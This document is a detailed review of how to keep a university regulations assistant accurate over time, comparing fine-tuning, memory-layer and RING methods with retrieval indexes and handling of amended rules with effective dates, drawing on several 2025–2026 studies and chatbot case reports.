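They reduced the drop to 11% with a different kind of layer. In the middle of the network, they replaced one MLP layer with a memory of a million slots, each consisting of a key and a value. For every token, the layer compares the current vector with the keys and reads the values of the best matches, 32 for each of four parallel lookups. It works rather like a retriever inside the model. When a new fact arrives, training changes only the slots that matter for that fact and little else. To find them, Lin and colleagues scored each slot i with a formula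 from document search:

score(i) = c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) · log[ (|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1) ]

Here c(i) is how often the new text uses slot i, |B| is the number of batches in a sample of general text (1,000), and n(i) is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that every batch uses scores zero, since log(1,001 / 1,001) = 0, so training does not change it. A slot that only nine batches use has its count multiplied by log(1,001 / 10) ≈ 4.6. The model learned the trivia facts with only the 500 highest-scoring slots changed at each step.

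That model had its memory layer from the start of training, whereas a university would begin with a model built by someone else. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to already trained models, again with little forgetting. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added them to a model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. Its exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, while its scores on two tests of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original model's. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but clearly lowered the scores on both forgetting tests. So the sparse method protects old knowledge partly by learning less, at least in small models.

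An assistant for university rules can forget trivia without much harm, but it must still be able to follow instructions. Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMKU-Bench*, using models that process images as well as text. They compared training on facts that contradicted what a model had known with training on facts that were simply new to it. For one model with 8 billion weights, full fine-tuning lowered an instruction-following score from 81.8 to 72.7 with new facts and to 62.8 with changed facts. LoRA did less harm, with scores of 77.6 for new facts and 74.1 for changed facts. A university mostly revises existing rules, which appears to be the more damaging case. But Fu and colleagues changed about 13,500 facts, many about plants and birds, and a university that updated ten rules might see much less damage.

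In the same experiment, editing methods did much worse than fine-tuning. The model gave 35% of the changed facts correctly after full fine-tuning and 30% after LoRA, but only 0.6% after editing with GRACE and 6% with WISE. When Fu and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the correct text in the prompt, the model got 67% right.

### Old answers that come back

Training a model on new documents can make it forget rules that haven't changed, and it may still repeat the old version of a rule that has. Hou, An and colleagues (2026) tested for the second problem in *From Memorization to Absorption*. They asked Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to write encyclopedia pages from memory, to record what it would say before training. A stronger model then rewrote the pages with different names, dates and figures. After training Qwen on 252 rewritten pages, they asked each simple question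 five times and counted a failure if the old answer appeared at all.

| Method | One fact | Two to four facts | Inference from facts | Old answer in any of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Tuning, an earlier training method | 35.1% | 8.3% | 30.5% | 38.1% |
| GRIN, the new training method | 54.6% | 34.4% | 42.4% | 24.1% |
| Retrieval, three passages | 70.8% | 7.3% | 37.7% | 8.9% |
| Source page in the prompt | 84.1% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.5% |

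The old answer reappeared for 24% of questions with the best overall training method and for up to 47% with the other methods in the main comparison. If an assistant gave the right deadline on four attempts and an outdated one on the fifth, a registrar would have trouble catching the error in testing.

Models also have trouble using facts in a form other than the one they learned in training. On a companion test with facts that were new to the model, a model trained with Self-Tuning correctly answered 54.5% of simple questions but 7.1% of questions that required an inference from the same pages. A student is quite likely to ask the second kind, such as "I enrolled in March. Is October too late?"

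GRIN improves on this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question eight times, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

If the model has never seen a fact, all eight attempts may score zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Hou and colleagues therefore add the correct answer to the group. If that answer scores 2 points, the average over the nine answers is 0.22 and the correct answer's advantage is 1.78, so training makes the model more likely to produce it.

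GRIN did better than retrieval on questions that combined several facts, which counts against retrieval as a general remedy. The retriever returned only three passages, and the facts were often on different pages. Hou and colleagues ran the older methods for up to 50 passes and found no improvement after about 15, which suggests that computing power is not what limits them. They tested only one round of updates, so it is unknown whether GRIN would still perform well over a year of resolutions.

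### RING

Xu and colleagues published a more ambitious system, RING, in August 2026. They argue that storing documents in a model's weights is easier than searching the weights afterwards. RING copies the model's MLP layers. The original layers, called the basic expert, stay frozen to preserve the model's existing knowledge, while the copy, called the knowledge expert, stores the documents. At each layer, a small router selects which expert processes each token.

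Training has three stages:

1. In continued pretraining, the knowledge expert memorizes the documents, cut into titled fragments of three sentences. Some of this training lets the model see the end of a passage while it predicts the beginning, which helps it memorize the passage as a unit. Only the weights that store the text change.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from 317,000 examples to write out the relevant fragment from memory and then answer from it. Only the router and a search gate inside the knowledge expert change, so this stage doesn't overwrite the stored text.
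3. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on 200,000 further examples. It earns rewards for using the right format, for recalling a fragment that matches the true one and for answering correctly.

The third stage matters most for accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 28.4% of English questions correctly with only the first two stages, compared with 35.1% with all three.

The documents were roughly 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, later than the base model's training data, with English translations. Xu and colleagues tested every method on 10,000 questions about them. The retrieval systems searched the same articles, and in the best system a second model reranked the top ten passages and kept three.

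| Method | Correct in English, 8B model | Correct in English, 14B model | Seconds to first token, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.8% | 7.3% | 0.30 |
| LoRA | 21.4% | 22.7% | 0.34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9% | 28.8% | 0.39 |
| Retrieval, top passage only | 33.8% | 31.8% | 1.81 |
| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% | 0.40 |
| Retrieval with reranking | 39.5% | 38.3% | 4.05 |

RING's lead in English on the 14-billion-weight model is the best evidence so far that a closed-book model can match good retrieval on new material. But that lead doesn't extend to Chinese, where retrieval with reranking won with both models, by 8.7 points on the smaller one and 1.9 on the larger. Part of the English lead comes from retrieval getting slightly worse with the larger generator, which is odd because both generators had the same passages to read. Every method got most of the questions wrong.

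The speed advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. RING begins its response with the recalled fragment, which can be up to 256 tokens long, so a student would wait longer for the answer than for the first token.

The experiment most relevant to premise 2 added documents over time. As the total rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the accuracy of full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to about 12%, while RING stayed above 30%. With replay, RING stayed above 33%, while full fine-tuning and KBLAM, another way of adding knowledge to a model, levelled off between roughly 18% and 25%. Separating new knowledge from old seems to prevent much of the forgetting. But the experiment did not test replacing old knowledge, which matters because a new resolution often contradicts an old one, whereas news articles mostly add facts.

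Xu and colleagues designed RING for collections that are "relatively stable". Refreshing its memory takes additional training, so they consider it less suitable for rapidly changing sources. The fragment it recalls may be a compressed or distorted version of the original, which makes an answer harder to trace. They also warn that specific information is harder to remove from weights than from an external collection, which matters most for personal data. Where an application needs exact citations or legal traceability, they suggest checking RING's answers against external documents, which means a university would still have to maintain the document collection.

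### When fine-tuning beats retrieval

One comparison from early 2026 appears to contradict much of this. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, at the University of California, Irvine, wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, with four options each. They tested three models with 7 billion weights, all trained on earlier text. The best of them had these accuracies:

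| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.326 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 0.392 |
| Retrieval | 0.753 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions | 0.884 |

Supervised fine-tuning scored highest, by 13 points, but in that condition the model chose among four options instead of writing answers. Yang and colleagues attached a classifier that scores each option and trained it to pick the right one. One language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training questions and another, GPT-4, wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages. Many test questions probably asked about facts that had already appeared in training, with the correct option marked.

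The classifier may also have learned what correct options tend to look like, since language models often write wrong options that differ in length or style. Results on QASC, a set of general science questions, are consistent with that. Supervised fine-tuning raised the same model's score there from about 0.4 to about 0.86, a large gain that did not depend on recent news. To measure the classifier's knowledge, someone would have to test it on passages that had produced no training questions, or ask it to answer without options, which a student asking about the English deadline wouldn't supply.

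Continued pretraining may have scored low because the model never saw most of the text. Yang and colleagues split the articles into 1,000-token pieces, but their general settings cut training sequences off at 300 tokens, and that limit may have applied here too. The study shows that new facts can influence a model's choices after training on enough questions, but not that the model could state those facts.

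Chhetri's study at Weber State is closer to the São Paulo case, because its 851 records came from departmental web pages and policy documents and the models wrote their answers. On 44 answerable questions, retrieval scored 0.909 for factual match, LoRA 0.614 and QLoRA 0.500. This comparison instead unfairly favors retrieval, because the index contained the documents behind the test questions, while the LoRA and QLoRA models had trained only on other documents. The retrieval system also used a larger generator, with 4 billion weights against 1.5 billion for the fine-tuned models.

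The retrieval system's score looks too high. A factual match of 0.909 means that 40 of its 44 answers counted as matches, yet Chhetri also reports that the system wrongly declined to answer 17 of the 44 questions. At least 13 answers must have counted as both refusals and matches. In a manual review of 30 answers per method, Chhetri found that the sources supported 93% of the retrieval system's answers and 27% of LoRA's.

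The study can also be read as a test of how a closed-book model behaves between updates. The LoRA model was like an assistant asked about a document published after its last training run. The LoRA model rarely declined to answer, and half of its reviewed answers contained invented information.

Virabyan (2026), in *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made a better-matched comparison at the Higher School of Economics in Russia, whose admissions office receives more than 2,000 inquiries a day. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 8,000 question–answer pairs that another model had written from the university's own admissions documents. Two team members assessed the replies to 210 past inquiries:

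| Method | Facts in general | Dates, URLs and other precise data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.7% | 48.3% |
| Retrieval only | 75.1% | 91.4% |
| Both | 92.7% | 88.3% |

Fine-tuning was nearly as good as retrieval for facts in general, and combining the two worked much better than either alone. But fine-tuning alone failed about half the time on dates and web addresses. Virabyan suggests using training for broad, stable knowledge and retrieval for details that change. That division is sensible for a university, since deadlines are the details that change most often and the ones a model gets wrong most often.

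A very small model can fail completely after fine-tuning. In *TAMUSA-Chat*, Alsmadi and Alsobeh (2026) fine-tuned a model with 135 million weights on 8,932 question-answer pairs for Texas A&M University–San Antonio. In their sample exchange, the model answers a question about dual-degree requirements by listing several that look invented, for programmes that include a biology degree abbreviated MBA.

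### Testing, waiting and replacing the base model

Since training can disturb any answer, builders should test all the important ones after each update, including answers about rules that haven't changed. If a staff member took three minutes to check each answer to the 592 USP test questions, one round would take almost 30 hours, compared with less than half an hour of computation. A language model could do most of the checking, as GPT-4 did for Kuratomi and colleagues, but somebody would then have to check how well it grades. Asking each question only once would miss many of the old answers that Hou and colleagues found by asking five times.

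Testing delays the release, and the delay matters to anyone who asks in the meantime. If the university releases an update every T days, and training and testing take d days, a new rule waits on average

T / 2 + d

days before the assistant knows it. With monthly updates and five days of work, that is 20 days. Weekly updates would reduce it to 8.5 days, but testing would then take most of one employee's time. An index needs tests too, and has maintenance costs of its own, but adding a document to it doesn't change how the model answers questions for which the retriever returns the same passages as before.

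Builders also have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on a new base model whenever the vendor retires the old one. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's software, which is cheap to make but expensive to maintain.

In May 2026 OpenAI notified developers of changes to its fine-tuning service, which is now closed to new users, according to *Flagship models*, the company's price page. A university that wanted to start now would have to go elsewhere. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the notice in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. Their fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

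*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, offers current customers further training of those two models. A university can also download an open model and keep it indefinitely, so no vendor can force a replacement. But as better models came out, the university would fall behind unless it repeated its fine-tuning on one of them. If the rules were in an index, it could switch to a better generator without any training, though it would still have to rerun its tests.

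## What it takes to keep a searchable document collection current

As Kuratomi and colleagues write, new documents "can be constantly added to the database" without retraining. But a new rule usually ends or limits an old one, and the builders then have the harder job of making sure that the assistant stops giving the old answer to people it no longer applies to. The São Paulo test could not show whether the system would manage this, because the team reviewed all 592 questions by hand to make sure that no two chunks could answer the same one. The system therefore never had to choose between an old and a new version of a rule.

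### From a changed page to a changed answer

The builders must first find out when a document has changed, usually by copying the institution's website again. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for applicants whose crawler, the program that copies web pages, takes up to 50 pages from each college. It waits 8 to 15 seconds between pages to spare the server. At that pace, copying 866 documents, the size of the USP collection, would take two to four hours. After copying the pages, the crawler compares each one with its previous copy and processes only those that differ.

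This check misses some changes. Somebody has to start each crawl by hand, and Liu and colleagues concede that this may not catch updates in time. The crawler also skips links to PDF files, a format universities often use for regulations. And if a university issues an amendment as a separate resolution, the page with the old regulation doesn't change, so a comparison finds nothing new there.

Parsing, which converts a page or PDF into plain text, can lose rules without an error message. Liu and colleagues remove menus and footers partly by deleting any block of text that appears on more than half of a site's pages. The same filter could delete a clause from programme regulations if most programmes share it word for word.

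How documents are split determines how much of the index has to change after an amendment. With fixed chunks of 2,000 characters, inserting a sentence on the first page shifts every later boundary and requires replacing all of that document's chunks. *A Multi-Agent RAG Architecture for University Information Management* (Bilgin, Gül and Akgün, 2026) describes an assistant for Bursa Technical University in Turkey that splits 97 official documents at the word "MADDE", which introduces each article. This produces 1,425 articles, and amending one changes only one chunk.

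Embedding the new chunks takes little compute, and the whole Bursa vector store takes up 29 MB. Builders have to recompute every vector only if they switch to another embedding model, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. With each update, they also have to delete the old chunks or mark them as expired, which requires a record of the document each chunk came from. Liu and colleagues build the new version of the index separately, check it, and then switch to it in one step, so nobody searches a half-updated collection.

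Outdated answers can also remain outside the index. Liu and colleagues suggest storing the answers to frequent questions to save money, but a stored answer about the English deadline would stay wrong until somebody cleared it. At Marburg, Trienes and colleagues worked with university staff to write 36 common questions and link each to the pages that answer it. Rerunning the scraper refreshes the pages, but staff still have to maintain the questions and links.

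The last step is to test the assistant again, because new documents can change answers that have nothing to do with them. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, expanded a searchable store of web pages from one section to seven and kept the model, prompt and retrieval method the same. A language model sometimes changes its answer even when nothing else has changed, so the study put each of 400 questions to the system twice with each store. It then subtracted the ordinary variation from the total:

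excess change = disagreement between stores − disagreement within a store = 21.125% − 10.875% = 10.25 points

Disagreement here is the share of answer pairs that a language model judged to differ in meaning. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. With the larger store, the system could name an actress it could not name before, but it also changed a correct answer about a ship to the name of a different ship. On 40 of the 400 questions, it gave one consistent answer with the small store and a different consistent answer with the large store. A dashboard showing only average accuracy would have shown almost none of these changes.

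A university that adds ten resolutions to 866 documents would probably see much less change. It can find the affected answers with little computation by running only the retriever on its test questions before and after the update, then checking the answers to questions for which the retriever returns different chunks or a different order.

### Why adding is easier than superseding

A retriever that searches by similarity and has no information about dates can't tell two versions of the same rule apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit.

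In the earlier toy example, clause V.1 had the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) and scored 0.88 for the student's question about the English certificate. An amended clause might have the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.58), which scores 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.29 = 0.87. Both score far above the parking rule's 0.27, but the old clause happens to rank first. Keyword search has the same problem, because the student's question contains neither "12" nor "six".

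The wrong version of a document can even match a query much better than the right one. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) searched for a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. That version doesn't have the setting, and its page ranked last of seven, behind pages for later versions that describe it. An outdated version would match better if a university abolished an exemption from its English test. A student asking about the exemption would use words that appear only in the old regulation, so the retriever would return that regulation unless somebody had removed or marked it.

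### One amendment in three kinds of index

Take an invented amendment to clause V.1. On 10 November 2026, the university publishes a resolution that shortens the English deadline for master's students from 12 months to six, but only for those who enrol on or after 1 February 2027. Three students ask when they have to hand in their certificates:

- Ana enrolled on 1 August 2026 and asks in April 2027. She has 12 months.
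- Bruno enrolled in March 2027 and asks in April 2027. He has six months.
- Carla asks in December 2026 and will enrol in March 2027. She will have six months.

| What the index does | Ana (12 months) | Bruno (6 months) | Carla (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appends the new clause and keeps the old one | Either answer | Either answer | Either answer |
| Replaces the old clause on publication | Wrong: 6 months, or no answer | Right | Right |
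| Replaces the old clause on 1 February | Wrong: 6 months, or no answer | Right | Wrong: 12 months |
| Stores effective dates and compares them with the date of the question | Wrong: 6 months, or no answer | Right | Wrong: 12 months |
| Stores effective dates and compares them with the date of enrolment | Right | Right | Right |

If an index adds new versions without removing old ones, the generator has to determine which clause applies. A capable model may work out the right answer if it receives both clauses and the student has mentioned her enrolment date. But if the k retrieved chunks include the old clause and not the new one, the assistant will tell Bruno and Carla that they have 12 months.

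If the index replaces old versions of a document with new ones, it will no longer contain the deadline that applies to Ana. If she doesn't mention when she enrolled, the assistant will probably tell her that she has six months, and in April she will conclude that she missed the deadline in February.

Effective dates help only if the builders compare them with the right date. Most students won't give their enrolment date unprompted, so the assistant has to ask for it. At USP, the enrolment date may still not be enough, because some regulations let existing students opt into the new rules.

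The university could avoid much of this trouble by republishing the whole regulation with both deadlines in it. Replacing the old text would then be safe, as long as both deadlines end up in the same chunk.

### Tests with outdated versions

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, the largest test of outdated documents in retrieval, from Wikipedia. They compared monthly copies from June 2024 onwards, found sentences whose facts had changed, and had language models write questions about them. The collection has 96,124 questions and 219,463 articles, with both current and historical versions. Its outdated documents closely resemble the current ones, which the team considers a limitation, but amended regulations also closely resemble the versions they replace.

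Ordinary keyword search put a current document among the top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older documents, the outdated share fell to 49.5%, but the current share fell too, to 70.2%. Penalizing documents for their age is a poor fit for university rules, because a regulation from 2014 may still be in force.

They also tested answer generation. Each generator received three passages in order of relevance, always including the correct one. The prompt included the current date, each document's last modification date, and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

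| Generator | Correct, with two irrelevant passages | Incorrect, with two irrelevant passages | Correct, with one irrelevant and one outdated | Incorrect, with one irrelevant and one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model expressed uncertainty. Adding one outdated passage more than tripled the share of wrong answers for every model, even though the right answer was in the prompt. Changing the order of the passages had opposite effects on different models. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, the largest model answered 90% of questions correctly with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. Qwen answered 42% correctly with the newer passage first and 70% with the older one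 first.

Each HoH question has a single current answer, so the benchmark can't represent Ana and Bruno, who ask the same question on the same day and need different answers. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases. A language model generated its 12,000 Korean questions, along with successive versions of invented laws, company policies, terms of service and university regulations. One category consists of rules that let some people, such as students who enrolled before a certain year, stay under an older version.

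Their method first retrieves candidates in the usual way and then reorders them with a combined score:

score = (1 − α) · S + α · T

S is the similarity to the question, and T is higher when the dates fit. The weight α is larger when the question contains a specific date. T depends mainly on the distance between a date t in the question and the period from s to e in which a clause applies. This distance is zero if t falls within the period, and otherwise the smaller of |t − s| and |t − e|. For Ana's enrolment on 1 August 2026, the old clause has a distance of zero and the new one a distance of 184 days, so the old clause moves up. If she doesn't mention the date, the method uses the date of her question instead and ranks the new clause higher, which is wrong for her.

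Nam and colleagues measured the results with nDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right documents are near the top. Plain keyword search scored 0.209 and their method scored 0.282. A strict filter that removed every document with the wrong effective dates scored only 0.168, worse than ignoring dates, but the same kind of filter scored 0.332 when it used the correct dates from the answer key. The strict filter probably did worse without those dates because it deletes the right document whenever a date is missing or misread, while lowering the document's score keeps it in the results. Even with their method, a right document was among the top ten for only 34% of the university questions.

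Stuhlmann and colleagues got much better results from strict filtering on real documents. One of their two test sets has 547 questions on 355 dated versions of five amended British Acts of Parliament. Plain retrieval answered 21–26% correctly, depending on the generator. Recording the version of every chunk and searching only the right version raised this to 65–70%. On the other set, which covers software documentation, plain retrieval scored 40.5%. With the same generator, a simple filter on document and version reached 85.5%, and a more elaborate index that stored the versions as a linked graph reached 86.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from labelling the versions, which any university could do.

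The two studies are compatible if the quality of the labels matters most. Software versions have official numbers and the British Acts have official dates, whereas Nam and colleagues had to deal with periods and exceptions in running text. Many questions in *VersionRAG* also name the version they concern. A student doesn't know that she falls under "the October 2014 version", so an assistant would have to work that out from her enrolment date.

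Some facts about changes are not stated in any version of a document. If someone asks when a deadline became six months, the old regulation may say 12 months and the new one six, but neither may mention the change. Stuhlmann and colleagues had a program compare consecutive versions and store the differences as separate records. With one generator, this raised accuracy on such questions about software from 59% to 86%. When they removed about three-quarters of the versions, the system could usually still place a change between two remaining versions, but it could rarely name the exact version that introduced it. This is a practical reason to archive old regulations with an end date instead of deleting them.

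The wording of an outdated rule's end date also matters. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied 317 real changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and found that outdated documents can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. For 50 of those changes, they gave four models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the rule ended. The dates alone changed the answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was a sentence or a small table. Smaller models improved less, and newer models may be better at inferring from dates alone that a rule has ended.

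The São Paulo system labeled each chunk with a title and a date. A sentence such as "applies only to students who enrolled before 1 February 2027" would be a stronger label because it would give the generator the information needed to answer both Ana and Bruno.

### How working systems handle it

Trienes and colleagues use a scraper at Marburg that replaces older versions of pages with whatever the website currently shows. This suits an assistant for applicants, since nearly all of them will enrol under the latest rules. It would suit an assistant for enrolled students less well, because they may be under earlier rules and a web page often shows only the current version.

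The assistant for American college applications ranks chunks from official sites highest, followed by lists of common questions and then forum posts. It also favours recent material, but it judges recency by when the crawler copied the page. An abandoned page from 2019 that was copied yesterday would therefore count as recent, even if its rules were no longer in force.

Bilgin and colleagues' assistant uses a fixed store of 97 documents, dated from 2003 to 2025, and can also run a live Google search limited to the university's website. New announcements can therefore reach students before anyone updates the store. But the generator may then receive an old regulation together with a newer announcement, a combination that caused many errors in HoH.

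Caseworkers who help people claim public benefits in the United States wanted a visible "last updated" date on every answer, according to Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025). Builders would have to decide which date to show. The date of the last crawl can make an old rule look new, and the date of the last edit may only reflect a corrected typo. The most useful label would show when the rule takes effect and when somebody last checked it.

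### The California college chatbots

The Markup's March 2026 investigation, *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems*, gives an example of what happens when nobody keeps a chatbot's information current. When reporters from The Markup and CalMatters asked East Los Angeles College's chatbot who the college's president was, it named Alberto Román, who had left the previous year to become chancellor of the district. It also gave the wrong hours and dates for the financial aid office. Fresno City College's chatbot, from the same supplier, sometimes gave wrong office hours and locations too. The Los Angeles district has approved about $3.8 million in chatbot contracts and amendments since 2021, covering the years to 2029.

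Unlike the USP assistant, the Los Angeles chatbot relied on a library of common questions and answers that staff maintained by hand, according to Betsy Regalado, an associate vice chancellor of the district. Staff at the nine colleges reviewed their entries at least once or twice a year. If a fact changes at a random time and nobody corrects it before the next review, the old answer stays for an average of three months with two reviews a year, or six months with one. The wrong president may therefore have come from an outdated entry rather than a retrieval failure, although The Markup did not trace the error to a particular entry.

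The case is therefore weak evidence about generating answers from retrieved documents, but it shows that even text that is very easy to edit can go out of date, because somebody has to notice the change and make the edit.

Santa Monica College had already replaced a similar library with a chatbot that uses ChatGPT and scans the college's website. It answered most of the reporters' questions correctly, though at first it left out the campus wellness centre when they asked about mental health counselling. We can't tell from this comparison how much the design mattered, because Santa Monica is a single college with a different supplier and staff who regularly update the website. Esau Tovar, its dean of enrolment services, told the reporters that the chatbot's accuracy depends on how current and complete the website is.

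The Los Angeles district planned to move all nine colleges to a chatbot that scrapes websites, possibly as early as late spring 2026. Staff would no longer have to copy each change into a separate library, but they would still have to correct the web pages, because the chatbot would give students any outdated information it found there, such as last term's financial aid hours.

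## How retrieval errors and generation errors combine

An assistant with a fully current collection can still give a student the wrong deadline if its retriever misses the relevant clause, or if its generator receives the clause but answers incorrectly. According to premise 4, building the two parts separately makes each stage more accurate. Kuratomi and colleagues measured their retriever and generators separately, so one can work out how much each contributed to the wrong answers.

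Let h be the hit rate, the share of questions for which a chunk containing the answer is among the k chunks retrieved. Then

overall score = h × (score after a hit) + (1 − h) × (score after a miss)

The first term is a product, so errors in the two parts compound. If the retriever finds the right chunk for 80% of questions and the generator answers 80% of those correctly, each part would look respectable when tested alone, but the assistant gets 64% of questions right, plus the few it can answer without the right chunk.

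### The São Paulo results

To make their 592 test questions, Kuratomi and colleagues gave GPT-4 random 2,000-character chunks from the 866 documents. A question written from a passage tends to reuse its vocabulary, which favours keyword search. The team therefore had GPT-4 reword every question as differently as possible. They ran five retrievers on both versions: BM25 and four small multilingual embedding models. With k = 5, the hit rates were:

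| Retriever | Original wording, 2,000-character chunks | Reworded, 2,000-character chunks | Original wording, 8,000-character chunks | Reworded, 8,000-character chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51% | 30% | 57% | 37% |
| Mpnet | 36% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| MiniLM | 40% | 27% | 11% | 11% |
| Distiluse v1 | 36% | 27% | 16% | 13% |
| Distiluse v2 | 21% | 15% | 10% | 8% |

With the small chunks, rewording the questions lowered BM25's score by 21 points and Mpnet's by only six, which left the two level. BM25 did better with 8,000-character chunks, but each of those holds four times as much text. A single large chunk contained the answer to 19% of the reworded questions, while five small chunks, with a similar total length, contained the answer to 30%.

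For the generation test, the team used Mpnet with the small chunks and tried four generators: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Mixtral, and Sabiá-2, a model for Portuguese. GPT-4 graded each answer as totally correct, mostly correct or incorrect. The published scores are consistent with giving these grades one point, half a point and zero, then converting the result to a percentage.

With k = 5, the retriever had 178 hits in 592 questions, or 30%. GPT-3.5 earned 92.5 points on those 178 questions, a score of 51.96. It earned 124.5 points on all 592, a score of 21.03. That leaves 32 points for the 414 misses, or about 7.7:

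21.03 ≈ 0.301 × 51.96 + 0.699 × 7.7

The same calculation works for the other generators:

| Generator | All questions | After a hit | After a miss (calculated) | No documents, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.03 | 51.96 | 7.7 | 13.68 |
| Llama 3 | 16.55 | 42.97 | 5.2 | 3.04 |
| Mixtral | 16.21 | 43.53 | 4.5 | 4.89 |
| Sabiá-2 | 18.91 | 47.19 | 6.8 | 6.58 |

GPT-3.5 scored 7.7 when the retriever missed and 13.68 with no documents. Irrelevant chunks may have lowered its score, but the two figures cover different sets of questions, and the 414 that the retriever missed could be harder to answer from memory. The other three models show no comparable drop. The grading scale gives no credit for declining to answer, so a generator that reports finding nothing scores zero, the same as one that invents a deadline, although the invented deadline does a student more harm.

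### What perfect retrieval could repair

If the questions the retriever missed were no harder to answer than the others, a perfect retriever would raise GPT-3.5's score from 21 to about 52. Nearly half the points would still be lost because GPT-4 would mark down answers even when the generator had the right chunk. A perfect generator with the existing retriever would score only 0.301 × 100 + 0.699 × 7.7 ≈ 35.5. The retriever was therefore the better part to fix first, with a possible gain of 31 points against 14. Fixing both would gain 79 points, far more than the sum of the separate gains, because a better generator raises the score more when it receives the right chunk more often.

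Raising k, the number of chunks retrieved, is an easy way to get more hits, but it also gives the generator more irrelevant text. Between k = 5 and k = 8, hits rose from 178 to 204 and GPT-3.5's score after a hit fell from 51.96 to 50.24, though its overall score still rose by a point. Mixtral and Sabiá-2 scored slightly higher after a hit with eight chunks than with five.

### How far to trust these numbers

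The paper reports 194 hits for k = 3, more than the 178 for k = 5. That is impossible with one ranking and one set of questions, because the top five chunks always include the top three. The correct number is almost certainly 149, with two digits swapped. All four generators' scores after a hit at k = 3 match a whole or half number of points out of 149, but none matches one out of 194. With 149 hits, the hit rate also rises plausibly with k, from 25% to 30% to 34%.

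The grading is a more serious problem. Kuratomi and colleagues graded Llama 3's answers by hand for the 178 hits at k = 5 and gave them a score of 88.20, while GPT-4 had given them 42.97. Neither grader was ideal, since the team was grading its own system and GPT-4 was comparing answers with references it had written itself. If the hand grades are right, Llama 3 lost only 12 points after a hit instead of 57, and nearly all the loss came from retrieval. Another of the team's measures, word overlap with the reference answer, barely changed when documents were added. GPT-3.5 scored 36.31 with five chunks and 35.08 with none.

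The models are also several generations old, and the team tried neither hybrid search nor reranking. All four generators scored 7 to 14 points higher with documents at k = 5, which is good evidence that giving a model documents helps. The team tested no jointly trained system and no fine-tuned model, so the results don't show whether modular systems are generally better than end-to-end ones.

In Virabyan's comparison at the Higher School of Economics, a general model with neither retrieval nor fine-tuning gave 22.3% of facts correctly, and adding either one alone more than tripled that share. Admissions staff rated the model with only fine-tuning 7.9 out of 10 and the model with only retrieval 7.5, even though the fine-tuned model got about half of the dates and web addresses wrong and was worse at deadlines than the retrieval model.

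### Finding the fault

Testing retrieval and generation separately revealed the São Paulo assistant's main fault, though it did not make the assistant accurate. The right chunk was missing for 70% of questions, and the team attributed this mainly to the multilingual embedding models. If a closed-book model gives a wrong deadline, its builders have no retrieved text to check.

This diagnosis doesn't require separate training, since people can also read the passages a jointly trained system retrieves. Separate training matters more for repairs, because builders can replace the embedding model in an afternoon, recompute the vectors and rerun the same questions, whereas a jointly trained generator may have adapted to the old retriever.

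Component tests, like separate training, need labels showing which chunk answers each question. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had to create these labels for an assistant that answers questions about deferred exams at MacEwan University in Canada. For each of 43 questions, three people read all ten chunks in the collection without seeing what the retriever had returned. Reading every chunk for each question would be impractical with USP's 4,780 chunks.

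Hit rates from different collections are also hard to compare. The MacEwan retriever returned a correct chunk among its top six for 89% of answerable questions, but six chunks drawn at random from ten would have included one for 73%. Its top-ranked chunk was correct 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, which is better evidence that the retriever works.

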